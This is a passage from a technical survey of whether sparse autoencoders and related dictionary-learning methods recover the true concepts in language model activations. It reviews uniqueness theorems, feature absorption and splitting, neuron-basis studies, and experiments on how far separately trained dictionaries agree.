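The results so far concern the best sparse code for each token, which an SAE's encoder (its learned formula for the codes) may not find. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study whether an SAE recovers the true concepts. They assume that concepts are active independently, that the SAE uses the same weights to encode and decode, and that training minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

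They prove that the true dictionary is an optimal solution, and the only one, under three conditions:

- The concepts are extremely sparse, so that a token almost never contains more than one.
- No two concept directions have a positive cosine.
- The SAE has exactly as many columns as there are concepts.

The condition on cosines limits the theorem to at most two concepts per dimension, because no more than 2d directions in d dimensions can have no positive cosines between them. At exactly 2d, the uniqueness claim fails. Suppose four concepts in the plane have directions (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). Rotating all four by 45 degrees gives another dictionary that reconstructs every activation perfectly, and without a sparsity penalty, training does not favor either dictionary.

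For less sparse concepts, Cui and colleagues describe two kinds of error. In their first example, the directions are (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the true amounts are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's codes are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept's amount has shrunk from the largest to the second largest, and the third concept has disappeared. But no method could recover the true amounts from this activation alone, because a token with true amounts 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have the same activation.

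The second example has three directions 120 degrees apart and true amounts 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which does not reproduce the activation. The codes 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce it exactly, because the three directions sum to zero. A method that fitted each token separately could find these codes, but they are not the true amounts. Part of the error therefore comes from the encoder and part from information lost in the activations.

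In a synthetic test with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, each SAE column responded to fewer concepts as the concepts became sparser. This agrees with the theory's general prediction, but the concept directions cannot meet the cosine condition, which allows at most 40 directions in 20 dimensions. Cui and colleagues also propose weighting the reconstruction error more heavily in dimensions that fewer concepts share. On the same kind of data, this weighting recovered the concepts more accurately when they were not very sparse.

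### What the training objective implies

All of these results assume that activations are a linear mixture of concepts. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training would produce such a mixture in the first place. In their model, a list of concept amounts z determines the input through an invertible nonlinear function. A network with m neurons learns to predict a label y, whose true probabilities are

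p(y | z) = softmax(Bz).

Softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities, and B is a fixed matrix with one row per label. For a language model, the label would be the next token. Let s be the rank of B after subtracting the average row from every row. Then s is the number of independent mixtures of the concepts that affect the prediction, so it can be much smaller than the number of concepts.

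If m is at least s, every best-trained network has activations that are linear in the concepts, apart from a component that doesn't affect the output. This is because such a network can match the true probabilities exactly. The log of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is linear in z, and it is also linear in the activations because the network ends in a linear map and a softmax. The part of the activations that affects the output is therefore linear in z.

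If m is smaller than s, the best network is generically nonlinear. A linear network would map some changes in the concepts to zero, so those changes would not affect its prediction, and a nonlinear network can do better. This theorem assumes that the concept amounts have a positive density throughout some open region. Strictly sparse concepts violate this assumption because vectors with only a few nonzero entries lie in lower-dimensional subspaces. The theorem therefore does not prove that superposition of sparse concepts makes activations nonlinear.

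Linearity still leaves the concepts mixed. Zhou and Klindt give two ways to separate them, the first of which uses sparsity. If each token has at most k active concepts and the true mixtures have spark above 2k, the network's linear map has the same spark, so sparse codes are again unique. To compute them, a researcher still needs to know the map or learn it from the activations.

The second way uses nonnegativity and an energy cost, and it makes each neuron respond to a single concept. It requires as many neurons as concepts, nonnegative concept amounts that follow exponential distributions given the label, and a fixed amount of variance within each label. The activations are then Az for an invertible matrix A, and the proof takes three steps:

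1. The activations are nonnegative even when only one concept is present, so A has no negative entries.
2. The average squared activity is a constant plus terms that multiply two entries in the same row of A. These terms are never negative.
3. Activity is lowest when every such product is zero, so each row has only one nonzero entry. Because A is invertible, each neuron has a different concept.

Mixing concepts takes more energy here, as in the least-energy theory of Dorrell and colleagues. But the result requires one neuron per concept, so it does not cover superposition.

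Zhou and Klindt tested each prediction on synthetic data. With s = 8, they compared linear and nonlinear encoders with 2 to 10 output neurons. The nonlinear encoders predicted better with fewer than eight neurons, and both kinds were nearly perfect with eight or more. This held for three distributions of the concepts.

The test of the single-neuron prediction used five concepts and 100 labels. Networks with linear outputs recovered only mixtures of the concepts, while those with nonnegative outputs slowly separated them. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs reached a correlation of 0.90 with the true concepts after a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all 10 did. With this weight decay, even linear outputs reached 0.968, so nonnegative neurons were not essential in practice. Nonnegative concepts mattered more, since giving each concept's amount a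 10% chance of a flipped sign lowered the correlation to 0.770, and a 50% chance lowered it to 0.049.

The sparse test is the closest to superposition, with 16 concepts in eight dimensions and one to three active at a time. Given the learned map, a sparse solver recovered the amounts of each concept almost perfectly, whereas a linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. An algorithm that had to learn the dictionary from the activations reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one concept was active, and a considerably lower one when more were active. Learning the dictionary was therefore harder than recovering the amounts with a known map, even in a small case where the codes are provably unique.

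### Log-probabilities instead of amounts

A different model of language leads to codes that are not sparse. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat a concept as a hidden variable with a few possible values, such as singular and plural. The hidden variables generate both the context and the next token. Under three conditions, the activations f that a model uses to predict the next token are approximately

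f ≈ A·(log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the context) + b,

where A is a matrix and b a constant vector. The first condition is that the next tokens are varied enough for their output vectors to span the activation space. The second is that the context almost determines the concepts. The third is that any two next tokens imply nearly the same joint distribution over all the concepts.

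This third condition is hard to reconcile with language. Liu and colleagues defend it by noting that each token involves only a few concepts. But if "cat" implies singular and "cats" implies plural, the two joint distributions have no overlap, however many other concepts the words share. The distance between them is then at its maximum, whereas the theorem requires it to approach zero.

If the formula does hold, sparsity has to take another form. A concept value that is certainly present has probability 1 and log-probability 0, while an absent one has a large negative log-probability. Most values are absent from most contexts, so most codes can be far from zero. The constant b cannot fully offset this, because absent values have different log-probabilities. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.00001 both mean that a value is almost certainly absent, but their logarithms differ by 6.9.

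Liu and colleagues apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead of their logarithms. They acknowledge that recovering the log-probabilities is ill-posed and that several sparse solutions may fit equally well, especially when concepts outnumber dimensions. They cite sparse dictionary theory to support uniqueness. However, the spark argument requires most codes to be exactly zero, so it does not apply to log-probabilities whose exponentials are small.

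## Do transformer activations meet the conditions?

Nobody knows the true dictionary or codes of a real language model, so researchers cannot check the uniqueness conditions directly. The available evidence comes from probability estimates, studies of single neurons, and the codes that SAEs learn.

### Pure tokens

Suppose a layer represents 4,096 concepts, and each is active on a token with probability 40/4,096, independently of the others. The average token then contains 40 concepts. A given concept occurs alone when it is active and the other 4,095 are not, which has probability

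(40/4096) × (1 − 40/4096)⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

In ten trillion tokens, the chance that any of the 4,096 concepts occurred alone would be about 0.14%. If the amounts of the active concepts follow an exponential distribution, also counting nearly pure tokens, in which one concept makes up at least 95% of the total amount, raises the probability only seven- or eightfold.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that concepts occur independently. Suppose 1% of tokens, perhaps punctuation marks or word fragments, contain one concept on average, while the rest still contain 40. A given concept would then occur alone on about one token in 1.1 million, and a large corpus would have many pure tokens for every concept. But correlation can also leave a concept with no pure token in any corpus, as it would if "labrador" never occurred without "dog". To tell whether every concept has a pure token,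 we would therefore need to know how much the number of concepts per token varies and which concepts always occur with others, as well as the average number per token.

The codes of a trained SAE may not help with this. TopK SAEs, a common type, keep a fixed number of the largest codes on each token. If that number is 40, no token looks pure, whatever the model represents.

### Anchor neurons

An anchor neuron is active for only one concept. In late 2026, two groups challenged the view that such neurons are rare. Earlier evidence had suggested this because most neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

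*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

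In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, but some were polysemantic, meaning they had several unrelated roles. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

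Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. They interpreted the vector that each neuron writes into the residual stream using the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts present at a model's intermediate layers. The J-lens averages the derivatives that link a layer to the output over many token positions. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens average.

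These results make anchor neurons more plausible than they seemed a few years ago, but they don't establish separability, which requires an anchor for every concept. With ten neurons and three concepts, for example, five neurons might respond only to the first concept, four only to the second, and one to both the second and the third. Then 90% of the neurons are pure, but the third concept has no anchor. Conversely, if 97 out of 100 neurons are mixtures and the other three each respond to only one concept, a different one for each neuron, the dictionary for those three concepts is separable. Separability therefore depends on the share of concepts that have an anchor, which none of these studies measured.

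Weak activations can also make an anchor only approximate. If "steam engine" is a concept of its own, for example, the Titanic neuron has some weight on it. The anchor algorithm can tolerate small weights like this. The small rise in loss found by Tigges and colleagues also suggests that a researcher could set weak activations to zero without losing much of the information the model uses, but any concept that appears only in weak activations would then disappear from the data.

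The output measurements don't show whether a neuron is an anchor in the activation matrix. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap can reasonably count this as one contribution. But the neuron is an anchor only if "John" is itself the concept. If the concepts are the software and the Gospel, the neuron belongs to both and is not an anchor for either.

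Clean neurons would also make pure tokens less likely. If every neuron stood for its own concept, the dictionary would be diagonal and factorization would return the neurons themselves. A pure token would then have to activate only one neuron in the layer, but 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a token's chosen experts were still active after the cut that raised the loss by 2.9%.

That count may be too low. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the test left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The post also reports measurements of 23 open models under the same 2.9% limit. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number per token, summed over all layers, rose from about 14,000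 to about 286,000.

### Scattering and hierarchies

The sufficiently scattered condition doesn't require pure tokens, so it seems easier to meet. It requires each of 4,096 concepts to be absent from at least 4,095 suitable tokens. With 40 concepts per token, each concept would be absent, on average, from about 990,000 of a million tokens. If the concepts were independent, these absences would probably be spread widely enough to meet the condition.

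But a single strict hierarchy violates the condition, however many tokens there are. Suppose "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, and let x be the vector with 0 for "dog" and 1 for every other concept.

1. This vector is an equal mixture of all concepts but one, so it lies in the round cone C, and cone(H) must contain it.
2. If cone(H) contains x, then x is a sum of nonnegative multiples of tokens' codes. The "dog" entries in this sum add up to 0. None of them is negative, so every token that contributes lacks "dog".
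3. A token that lacks "dog" also lacks "labrador". The sum therefore has 0 for "labrador", but x has 1.

There is one such vector for each concept. Barbarino and colleagues show that C may touch the boundary of a sufficiently scattered cone only at multiples of these vectors. The same argument covers a component that is present in every token, because no nonnegative combination of tokens can produce the vector in which that component is 0.

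A strict hierarchy makes the factorization ambiguous because it fails Laurberg and colleagues' necessary condition for plain NMF. Failing the scattered condition alone would not prove this. We can also write down the alternative factorization. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors for "dog" and "labrador", and take three tokens about dogs, the third about a labrador, with activations a, a and a + b.

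| Dictionary | Codes of the two other dogs | Codes of the labrador |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" (a) and "labrador" (b) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| "dog" (a) and "dog plus labrador" (a + b) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The second dictionary gives the tightest cone that contains the data, and the minimum-volume criterion selects it. When we rescale each concept's codes to sum to one, the first dictionary becomes 3a and b, which enclose an area of 3, and the second becomes 2a and a + b, which enclose an area of 2. A penalty on the sum of the codes also favours the second dictionary. With directions of length one, the labrador token's codes sum to 2 under the first dictionary and 1.41 under the second.

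Under the second dictionary, "dog" is inactive on the labrador token. SAE researchers call a learned direction together with its codes a feature, and they call this pattern feature absorption. In one reported case, a feature for words beginning with S failed to activate on the word "short", which had its own feature. Here the absorption is complete because the labrador token has equal amounts of both concepts. If the proportions varied between labrador tokens, the second direction would align with the token that had the most "labrador" relative to "dog", and "dog" would stay partly active on the others.

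A real hierarchy may have exceptions. Tokens in an article about Labrador, the region of Canada, might contain some of the Labrador concept without any of the dog concept. Even one such token could restore the exact condition, but the uniqueness guarantee would then depend on a few tokens, and a little noise in them could undo it.

The word "absorption" has a second meaning in this literature. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary that keeps the broad direction and loses the narrow ones. In their model, each narrow concept has the direction v + αr. Here v is the broad direction that the family shares, r is a perpendicular direction of the concept's own, and both have length one. Suppose k narrow concepts are active at once and each active code costs λ. Coding them separately costs λk. The broad direction alone costs λ, plus a reconstruction error of α²k,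 so it is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k/(k−1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.33 for four. With one active concept, the broad direction never gives a lower loss. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore remove "labrador" from the dictionary if several breeds tend to occur together.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For families of words such as fruits, they measured how much more closely the SAE's directions matched the broad concept than its members. Across families held out for a final test, this gap followed the order the theory predicts, with correlations of −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another (the theory predicts a negative sign). The effect did not appear in groups of unrelated words. Because they measured the directions in the dictionary, the results don't show which features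 are active on a given token.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Minimum volume and the three-token example explain why one particular alternative wins. A more general result covers any data, with no assumption that a true dictionary exists. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the problem that a standard SAE approximates:

minimize the average over tokens of ‖x − Wh − b‖² + 2λ·sum(h), with h ≥ 0 and every column of W of length one.

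Here b is a constant vector and, unlike in an SAE, each token's codes h can be chosen freely. No small change to an optimal dictionary can lower the total, which restricts the features such a dictionary can contain.

1. Change feature d's codes slightly by adding a small multiple of another feature's codes, or of a mixture of several.
2. If some of d's codes become negative, raise all of them by the same amount until none is. The constant b can cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the penalty goes up.
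3. Compare this cost with the saving elsewhere. The saving depends on the angles between the directions, because features that point the same way explain some of the same data.
4. If any such change lowers the total, the dictionary was not optimal.

A feature's scaled amount on a token is its amount there divided by its average amount over all tokens, minus one, so it is −1 when the feature is off. Each token where feature d is off gives a list of the other features' scaled amounts. The dictionary can be optimal only if the convex hull of these lists contains the list of negated cosines between d's direction and every other feature's direction.

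For two features that are both off on some token, the condition is a single inequality:

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of (second feature's amount)/(its average amount) on tokens where the first is off.

Two independent sparse features meet the condition whatever the angle between their directions, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off. Two features that are never off together can fail the condition if their directions are close. Dorrell trained two-column dictionaries on three toy datasets with different angles between the concepts, and the columns mixed the concepts substantially only where the condition failed.

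Features in a strict hierarchy always fail this condition. "Labrador" is off on every token where "dog" is off, so the right-hand side is 0 and the condition could hold only if the two directions were identical. No optimal dictionary therefore contains both features, even if the model represents both concepts.

An SAE can avoid this problem through absorption, in which "dog" becomes "dog other than labrador", or through feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into features for its digits, its letters and so on. Both changes turn a hierarchy into categories that never occur together. Such categories always satisfy the condition if the directions are perpendicular and some tokens belong to none of the categories. Dorrell concludes that splitting is not evidence that networks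 lack hierarchies, since the method would split a hierarchy anyway.

The same reasoning applies to concepts missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", an optimal solution must add some of the "labrador" direction to the "dog" feature, even if the two directions are perpendicular. But a concept that varies widely while each feature is off can stay in the reconstruction error.

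Pure tokens help in this theory too, though less than one might expect. Dorrell proves that features for single concepts satisfy the hull condition if every concept has a pure token, some token contains no concepts, and the ratio of each concept's average amount to its amount on its pure token is small enough. When the directions are perpendicular, his proof requires the ratios for all concepts except the one being tested to add up to at most one. If the amounts on pure tokens are typical, each ratio is how often the concept occurs, so with 40 concepts per token the ratios add up to about 40, well above the limit of one. This requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so such codes may still satisfy the hull condition because of tokens that contain several concepts.

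### Tests on GPT-2

Dorrell tested the hull condition on a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained on layer 8 of the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The test used 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which the SAE was trained. About 3,700 features were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

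This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because a single token can make a pair pass. Suppose "labrador" has a direction perpendicular to "dog" and is active on 1% of tokens, always with amount 1, so its average amount is 0.01. One token with as little as 0.01 of "labrador" and no "dog" then satisfies the inequality. The pairwise test therefore detects strict or very nearly strict hierarchies and would miss most looser ones.

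A larger set of features can also fail the condition even if every pair in it passes. For the 25 features closest to failing, Dorrell tested the condition against up to 100 other features at once. No set failed on OpenWebText, English Wikipedia or two other broad text collections.

To check that the test could fail at all, Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, using the same text.

| Layer | Variance the SAE leaves unexplained | Violating pairs |
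|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

Every violation was a strict hierarchy, in which the narrower feature occurs only when the broader one does. In layer 6, one feature was the broader member of 18 of the 22 pairs. In layer 8, this feature is active on 6–38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions in a passage. In layer 6, it is active on every token at those positions, so features that occur only early in a passage always occur with it. The figure for layer 10 is weak evidence about concepts, because the SAE's reconstruction error there is 138%, which is worse than a constant would achieve.

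Other kinds of text also produced violations. On French and German Wikipedia, a feature for foreign words in English text was active almost everywhere, and some grammar features were active only where it was. One of those grammar features had been active 2,129 times on English text, 2,115 of them without the foreign-word feature. On Python code, a feature that responds to islands and beaches in English prose was active only where a feature for stray spaces was. These hierarchies do not exist in the SAE's training text, but arise because a feature that is selective on one kind of text can be active almost all the time on another.

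Code also produced failures that the pairwise test missed. Among the 25 features tested against larger sets, two failed on code in general and three on Python. In these sets, one feature was active on nearly every indentation space, and each of 20 or more others was active at a different indentation depth.

The condition on reconstruction errors showed a similar pattern. Dorrell calculated the smallest penalty λ at which the errors would be consistent with an optimal dictionary and divided it by the penalty used in training. A ratio above one violates the condition. The ratio was between 0.19 and 0.35 on OpenWebText and on English, French and German Wikipedia, but between 1.0 and 1.9 on code.

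A researcher could use such checks to see whether an SAE still suits the text at hand. But the checks cover only necessary conditions for an optimum, so a dictionary can pass them without being the best one.

### Dense features and endless splitting

A component present in every token violates the scattered condition, but SAEs still have to represent it. Researchers found that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 learn some dense features, which are active on 10–50% of tokens. These features often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. The pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative codes.

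Dorrell explains the pairs by solving the case of a single quantity that varies from token to token. Suppose its values on five tokens are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the constant b at 1, one feature can encode the differences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 10. With b at the median, 3, one feature encodes the two higher values as 1 and 2, and an opposite feature encodes the two lower values as 2 and 1, so the codes sum to 6. When the penalty λ is small, b always lies at the median, so neither feature is active on more than half the tokens. If the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half the tokens, the median is that lowest value and one feature is enough.

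An opposite pair in an SAE may therefore be one quantity that the method has split in two. The split is at the median of the training data, so changing the mix of texts could move it even if the model stayed the same.

The penalty also explains why features keep splitting as SAEs get larger. If two features are active on a token, a third feature that points at the token's activations can reconstruct them equally well with a smaller code. With unlimited columns, the best solution has at most one active feature per token. Tokens can share a feature only if they lie on the same ray from b, and tokens within distance λ of b need no feature. When Dorrell trained a 30-column dictionary on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four columns were ever active, one for each arm.

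Language model activations are unlikely to fall on a few rays, so splitting has no obvious stopping point before nearly every token has its own feature. At that limit, the best solution to the objective is a list of examples rather than the concepts they share. Real SAEs are far from this limit because they have far fewer columns than training tokens, so their size partly determines how finely they divide the concepts.

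### Testing a condition on learned codes

The true codes are unknown, so researchers have to check separability or scattering on fitted codes. This makes the test circular, because fitted codes can meet these conditions even when the true codes do not, as with the wrong triangle around the hexagon.

In the dog example, the true codes break the scattered condition, but the codes for "dog" and "dog plus labrador" meet it because they are separable. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, each token has at most one active feature. Every feature in use then has a pure token, so the codes are again separable and meet the condition, no matter how many concepts the model combined in those tokens.

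The GPT-2 results have this limitation too. Any optimal dictionary passes the hull condition, even one that has replaced a hierarchy with separate categories. There were no violations on OpenWebText, but we would expect that if training had worked well, whether or not the model's own concepts form hierarchies. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* similarly warns that an SAE that meets its measurable version of the restricted isometry property may not have recovered the process that generated the data.

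Labels from outside the factorization would only partly solve the problem. If a person marks every token that refers to a dog and every token that refers to a labrador, the second set will be a subset of the first. But these labels describe the text, and the model might represent labradors with a single direction, without also activating a "dog" direction. The SAE's "dog other than labrador" would then be correct.

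No one appears to have published a direct test of the sufficiently scattered condition on language model activations. The closest substitute is Dorrell's test with sets of up to 100 features. If the feature directions are perpendicular, it checks whether tokens without feature d can be combined so that every other feature in the set has the same proportion to its average. The combination is the vector from the hierarchy proof, restricted to the chosen set. A complete check of that one requirement would compare each of the 24,576 features with all the others, and would still cover only the easier part of the scattered condition. Even if the codes met the whole condition, the minimum-volume theorem would not guarantee that this dictionary is unique, because the dictionary has far more columns than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

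## Whether separately trained dictionaries agree

Researchers cannot check whether a model's true codes satisfy the uniqueness conditions, but they can train the same method again and compare the results. If the runs fit equally well but produce different concepts, the procedure does not determine the concepts.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret than disagreement. A criterion can have a unique solution that is wrong, as minimum volume does for the hexagon at t = 0.4, and every successful run would then return the same wrong dictionary. Runs can also agree because they started from the same initialization.

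### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 columns and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The runs differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

A dictionary's columns have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair the columns of one dictionary with those of the other. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the dictionary columns and once on the encoders' weight vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared. For an SAE with 131,072 columns trained on an MLP of Llama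 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as the researchers added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. A clear label therefore does not show that a second run would find the same feature.

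Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or when more features were active per token, and it rose with longer training. The effect of more active features is consistent with the sparse uniqueness theorems, whose conditions are harder to satisfy as that number grows. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the training loss. Their result shows that training does not determine the features uniquely. It does not show that the objective has several equally good solutions, because they do not compare how well the runs fit.

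Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They pair the columns in the same way but report the average absolute cosine over all pairs. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 columns on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, the average across three runs was 0.80, while unrelated random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.15. However, the researchers tried several training settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical value.

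An average cosine of 0.80 could mean that every pair is 37 degrees apart, or that four fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest unrelated. The data of Song and colleagues look more like the second case. About 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. A language model compared the written explanations for a sample of these pairs and rated their similarity at 8.3 out of 10 on average. The few pairs with cosines near 0.1 scored 1.7. Frequent features were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common group and 0.51 for the rarest.

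The two papers report opposite results on which SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than with TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the standard SAE had many columns that were almost never active, which lowered its average. How a study treats such columns can therefore affect the ranking.

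### What disagreement leaves open

Separately trained dictionaries can disagree even when each one contains nearly all the true concepts. Song and colleagues showed this with artificial data built from 80 known concepts. SAEs with 160 columns matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched each other with an average of only 0.77. When an SAE has spare columns, several can match one concept about equally well, and the best match can differ between runs. When the SAEs had only 80 columns for 800 concepts, the average cosine fell to 0.75 with the true directions and 0.60 between runs.

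In a smaller test with 16 concepts in eight dimensions and 16 dictionary columns, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for matching the true directions and standard SAEs scored 0.63. Two unrelated sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs had learned almost nothing about the true directions.

Song and colleagues use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries to explain TopK's success. The theorem can't account for the 0.80 agreement on Pythia, because it requires more tokens than any corpus contains for 16,384 columns, even with only two active features per token.

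### Stable directions with unstable codes

A researcher who reads concepts off a token needs the codes to be stable as well as the dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello define stability for both. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same source, with dictionaries W and W′ and codes h(x) and h′(x) for an activation vector x. The method is nearly identifiable if some matrix Π that only reorders concepts and flips their signs gives

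‖h(x) − Πh′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ for almost every x, and ‖W − W′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂.

The definition allows sign flips because the paper also studies SAEs with negative codes. It covers only repeatability, not whether the SAEs find true concepts. Almost any pair of SAEs would satisfy it if ε₁ and ε₂ were large enough, so it is informative only when both are small.

The paper then proves that a perfectly stable dictionary can still have unstable codes. The proof uses a dictionary with two pairs of directions in the same plane, such as (1,0) and (0,1) together with (2,1)/√5 and (1,2)/√5. The activation (1,1) has codes 1 and 1 on the first pair, and about 0.75 and 0.75 on the second. Each pair reconstructs the activation exactly with two concepts, so two encoders could share this dictionary and assign entirely different concepts to the token.

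This is an existence proof, and it constructs an extreme dictionary, whose columns all lie in a space of k dimensions, where k is the number of active concepts. Some of the alternative codes are also negative, which a standard SAE does not allow. For example, the activation (1,0) has codes of about 1.49 and −0.75 on the second pair.

### A near-uniqueness theorem

The paper also proves a positive result. Two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if both meet these conditions:

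- **Separated directions.** Restricted isometry, which keeps different sparse codes from producing similar activations, holds for the combined active concepts of any two observed tokens. The classical version requires it for every possible combination.
- **Varied combinations.** For every concept, some two tokens share that concept and no other. For every two concepts, there are also two tokens with nothing in common, one containing each concept.
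- **Varied amounts.** Among tokens with the same active concepts, the amounts fill a region of k dimensions instead of lying on a thinner surface.
- **Accurate codes.** The reconstruction error never exceeds a small limit ε, and the codes are the best-fitting amounts for the concepts that are active. Activations must also be bounded in length.

The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as ε does. The proof adapts the earlier argument about the planes for baseball and politics to allow for noise.

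After the paper was accepted, the researchers worked to formalize its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original condition on varied amounts was too weak, and the version above is the corrected one.

A strict hierarchy in the learned codes violates the condition on combinations, since any two tokens that share "labrador" also share "dog". A feature that is active on every token violates it too, because any two tokens that share another feature also share this one.

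Actual errors are also far above the theorem's limit. With 40 active concepts and activations scaled to length one, the formula in the proof requires every error to be below 0.01. The paper's SAEs, trained on Pythia-160M, have mean squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18, so a typical error is about 0.4. The theorem shows which properties should help, but it does not guarantee any agreement between these SAEs.

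### From synthetic data to Pythia

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the standard TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first keeps the codes with the largest absolute values and lets them be negative, so the dictionary no longer needs opposite pairs of columns. The second adds a training penalty for violating restricted isometry. The third replaces the one-step encoder with a five-step one that refines the codes.

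On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and 40 active concepts, the changes together raised the average cosine between paired directions from 0.606 to 0.999. They also raised the overlap of active concepts, the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either, from 0.113 to 0.997. However, the standard SAE was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the true codes had both signs, so an SAE with nonnegative codes would have needed twice as many columns as it had. On a harder dataset with clustered directions, the full set of changes reached a cosine of 0.932 and an overlap of 0.873.

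The results on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M were quite different.

| SAE | Cosine between directions | Overlap of active concepts | Difference between codes | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 | 0.166 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 | 0.177 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 | 0.148 |

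For the standard SAE, the two runs seem to agree fairly well by cosine (0.813), but only about 23 of the 40 concepts active in one run were also active in the other (an overlap of 0.398). Part of this gap comes from directions that had no real match in the other run, so the effect in the theorem does not explain all of it.

Success on artificial data was a poor guide to which method would be stable on a real model. The method that did best on artificial data had the lowest cosine and the lowest overlap between training runs on Pythia, even though it reconstructed the activations best. Its codes still differed less between runs than the standard SAE's, which suggests that many of its mismatches were small. The researchers suspect that separate runs get stuck in different solutions.

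To separate the encoder's contribution from the dictionary's, they also discarded the encoders and computed new codes from each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one concept at a time to reduce the remaining error. On Pythia, this lowered the overlap for every method, so the simple encoder was not the main obstacle there. The isometry penalty raised the overlap of these recomputed codes from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory would suggest, but it lowered the overlap of the SAE's own codes.

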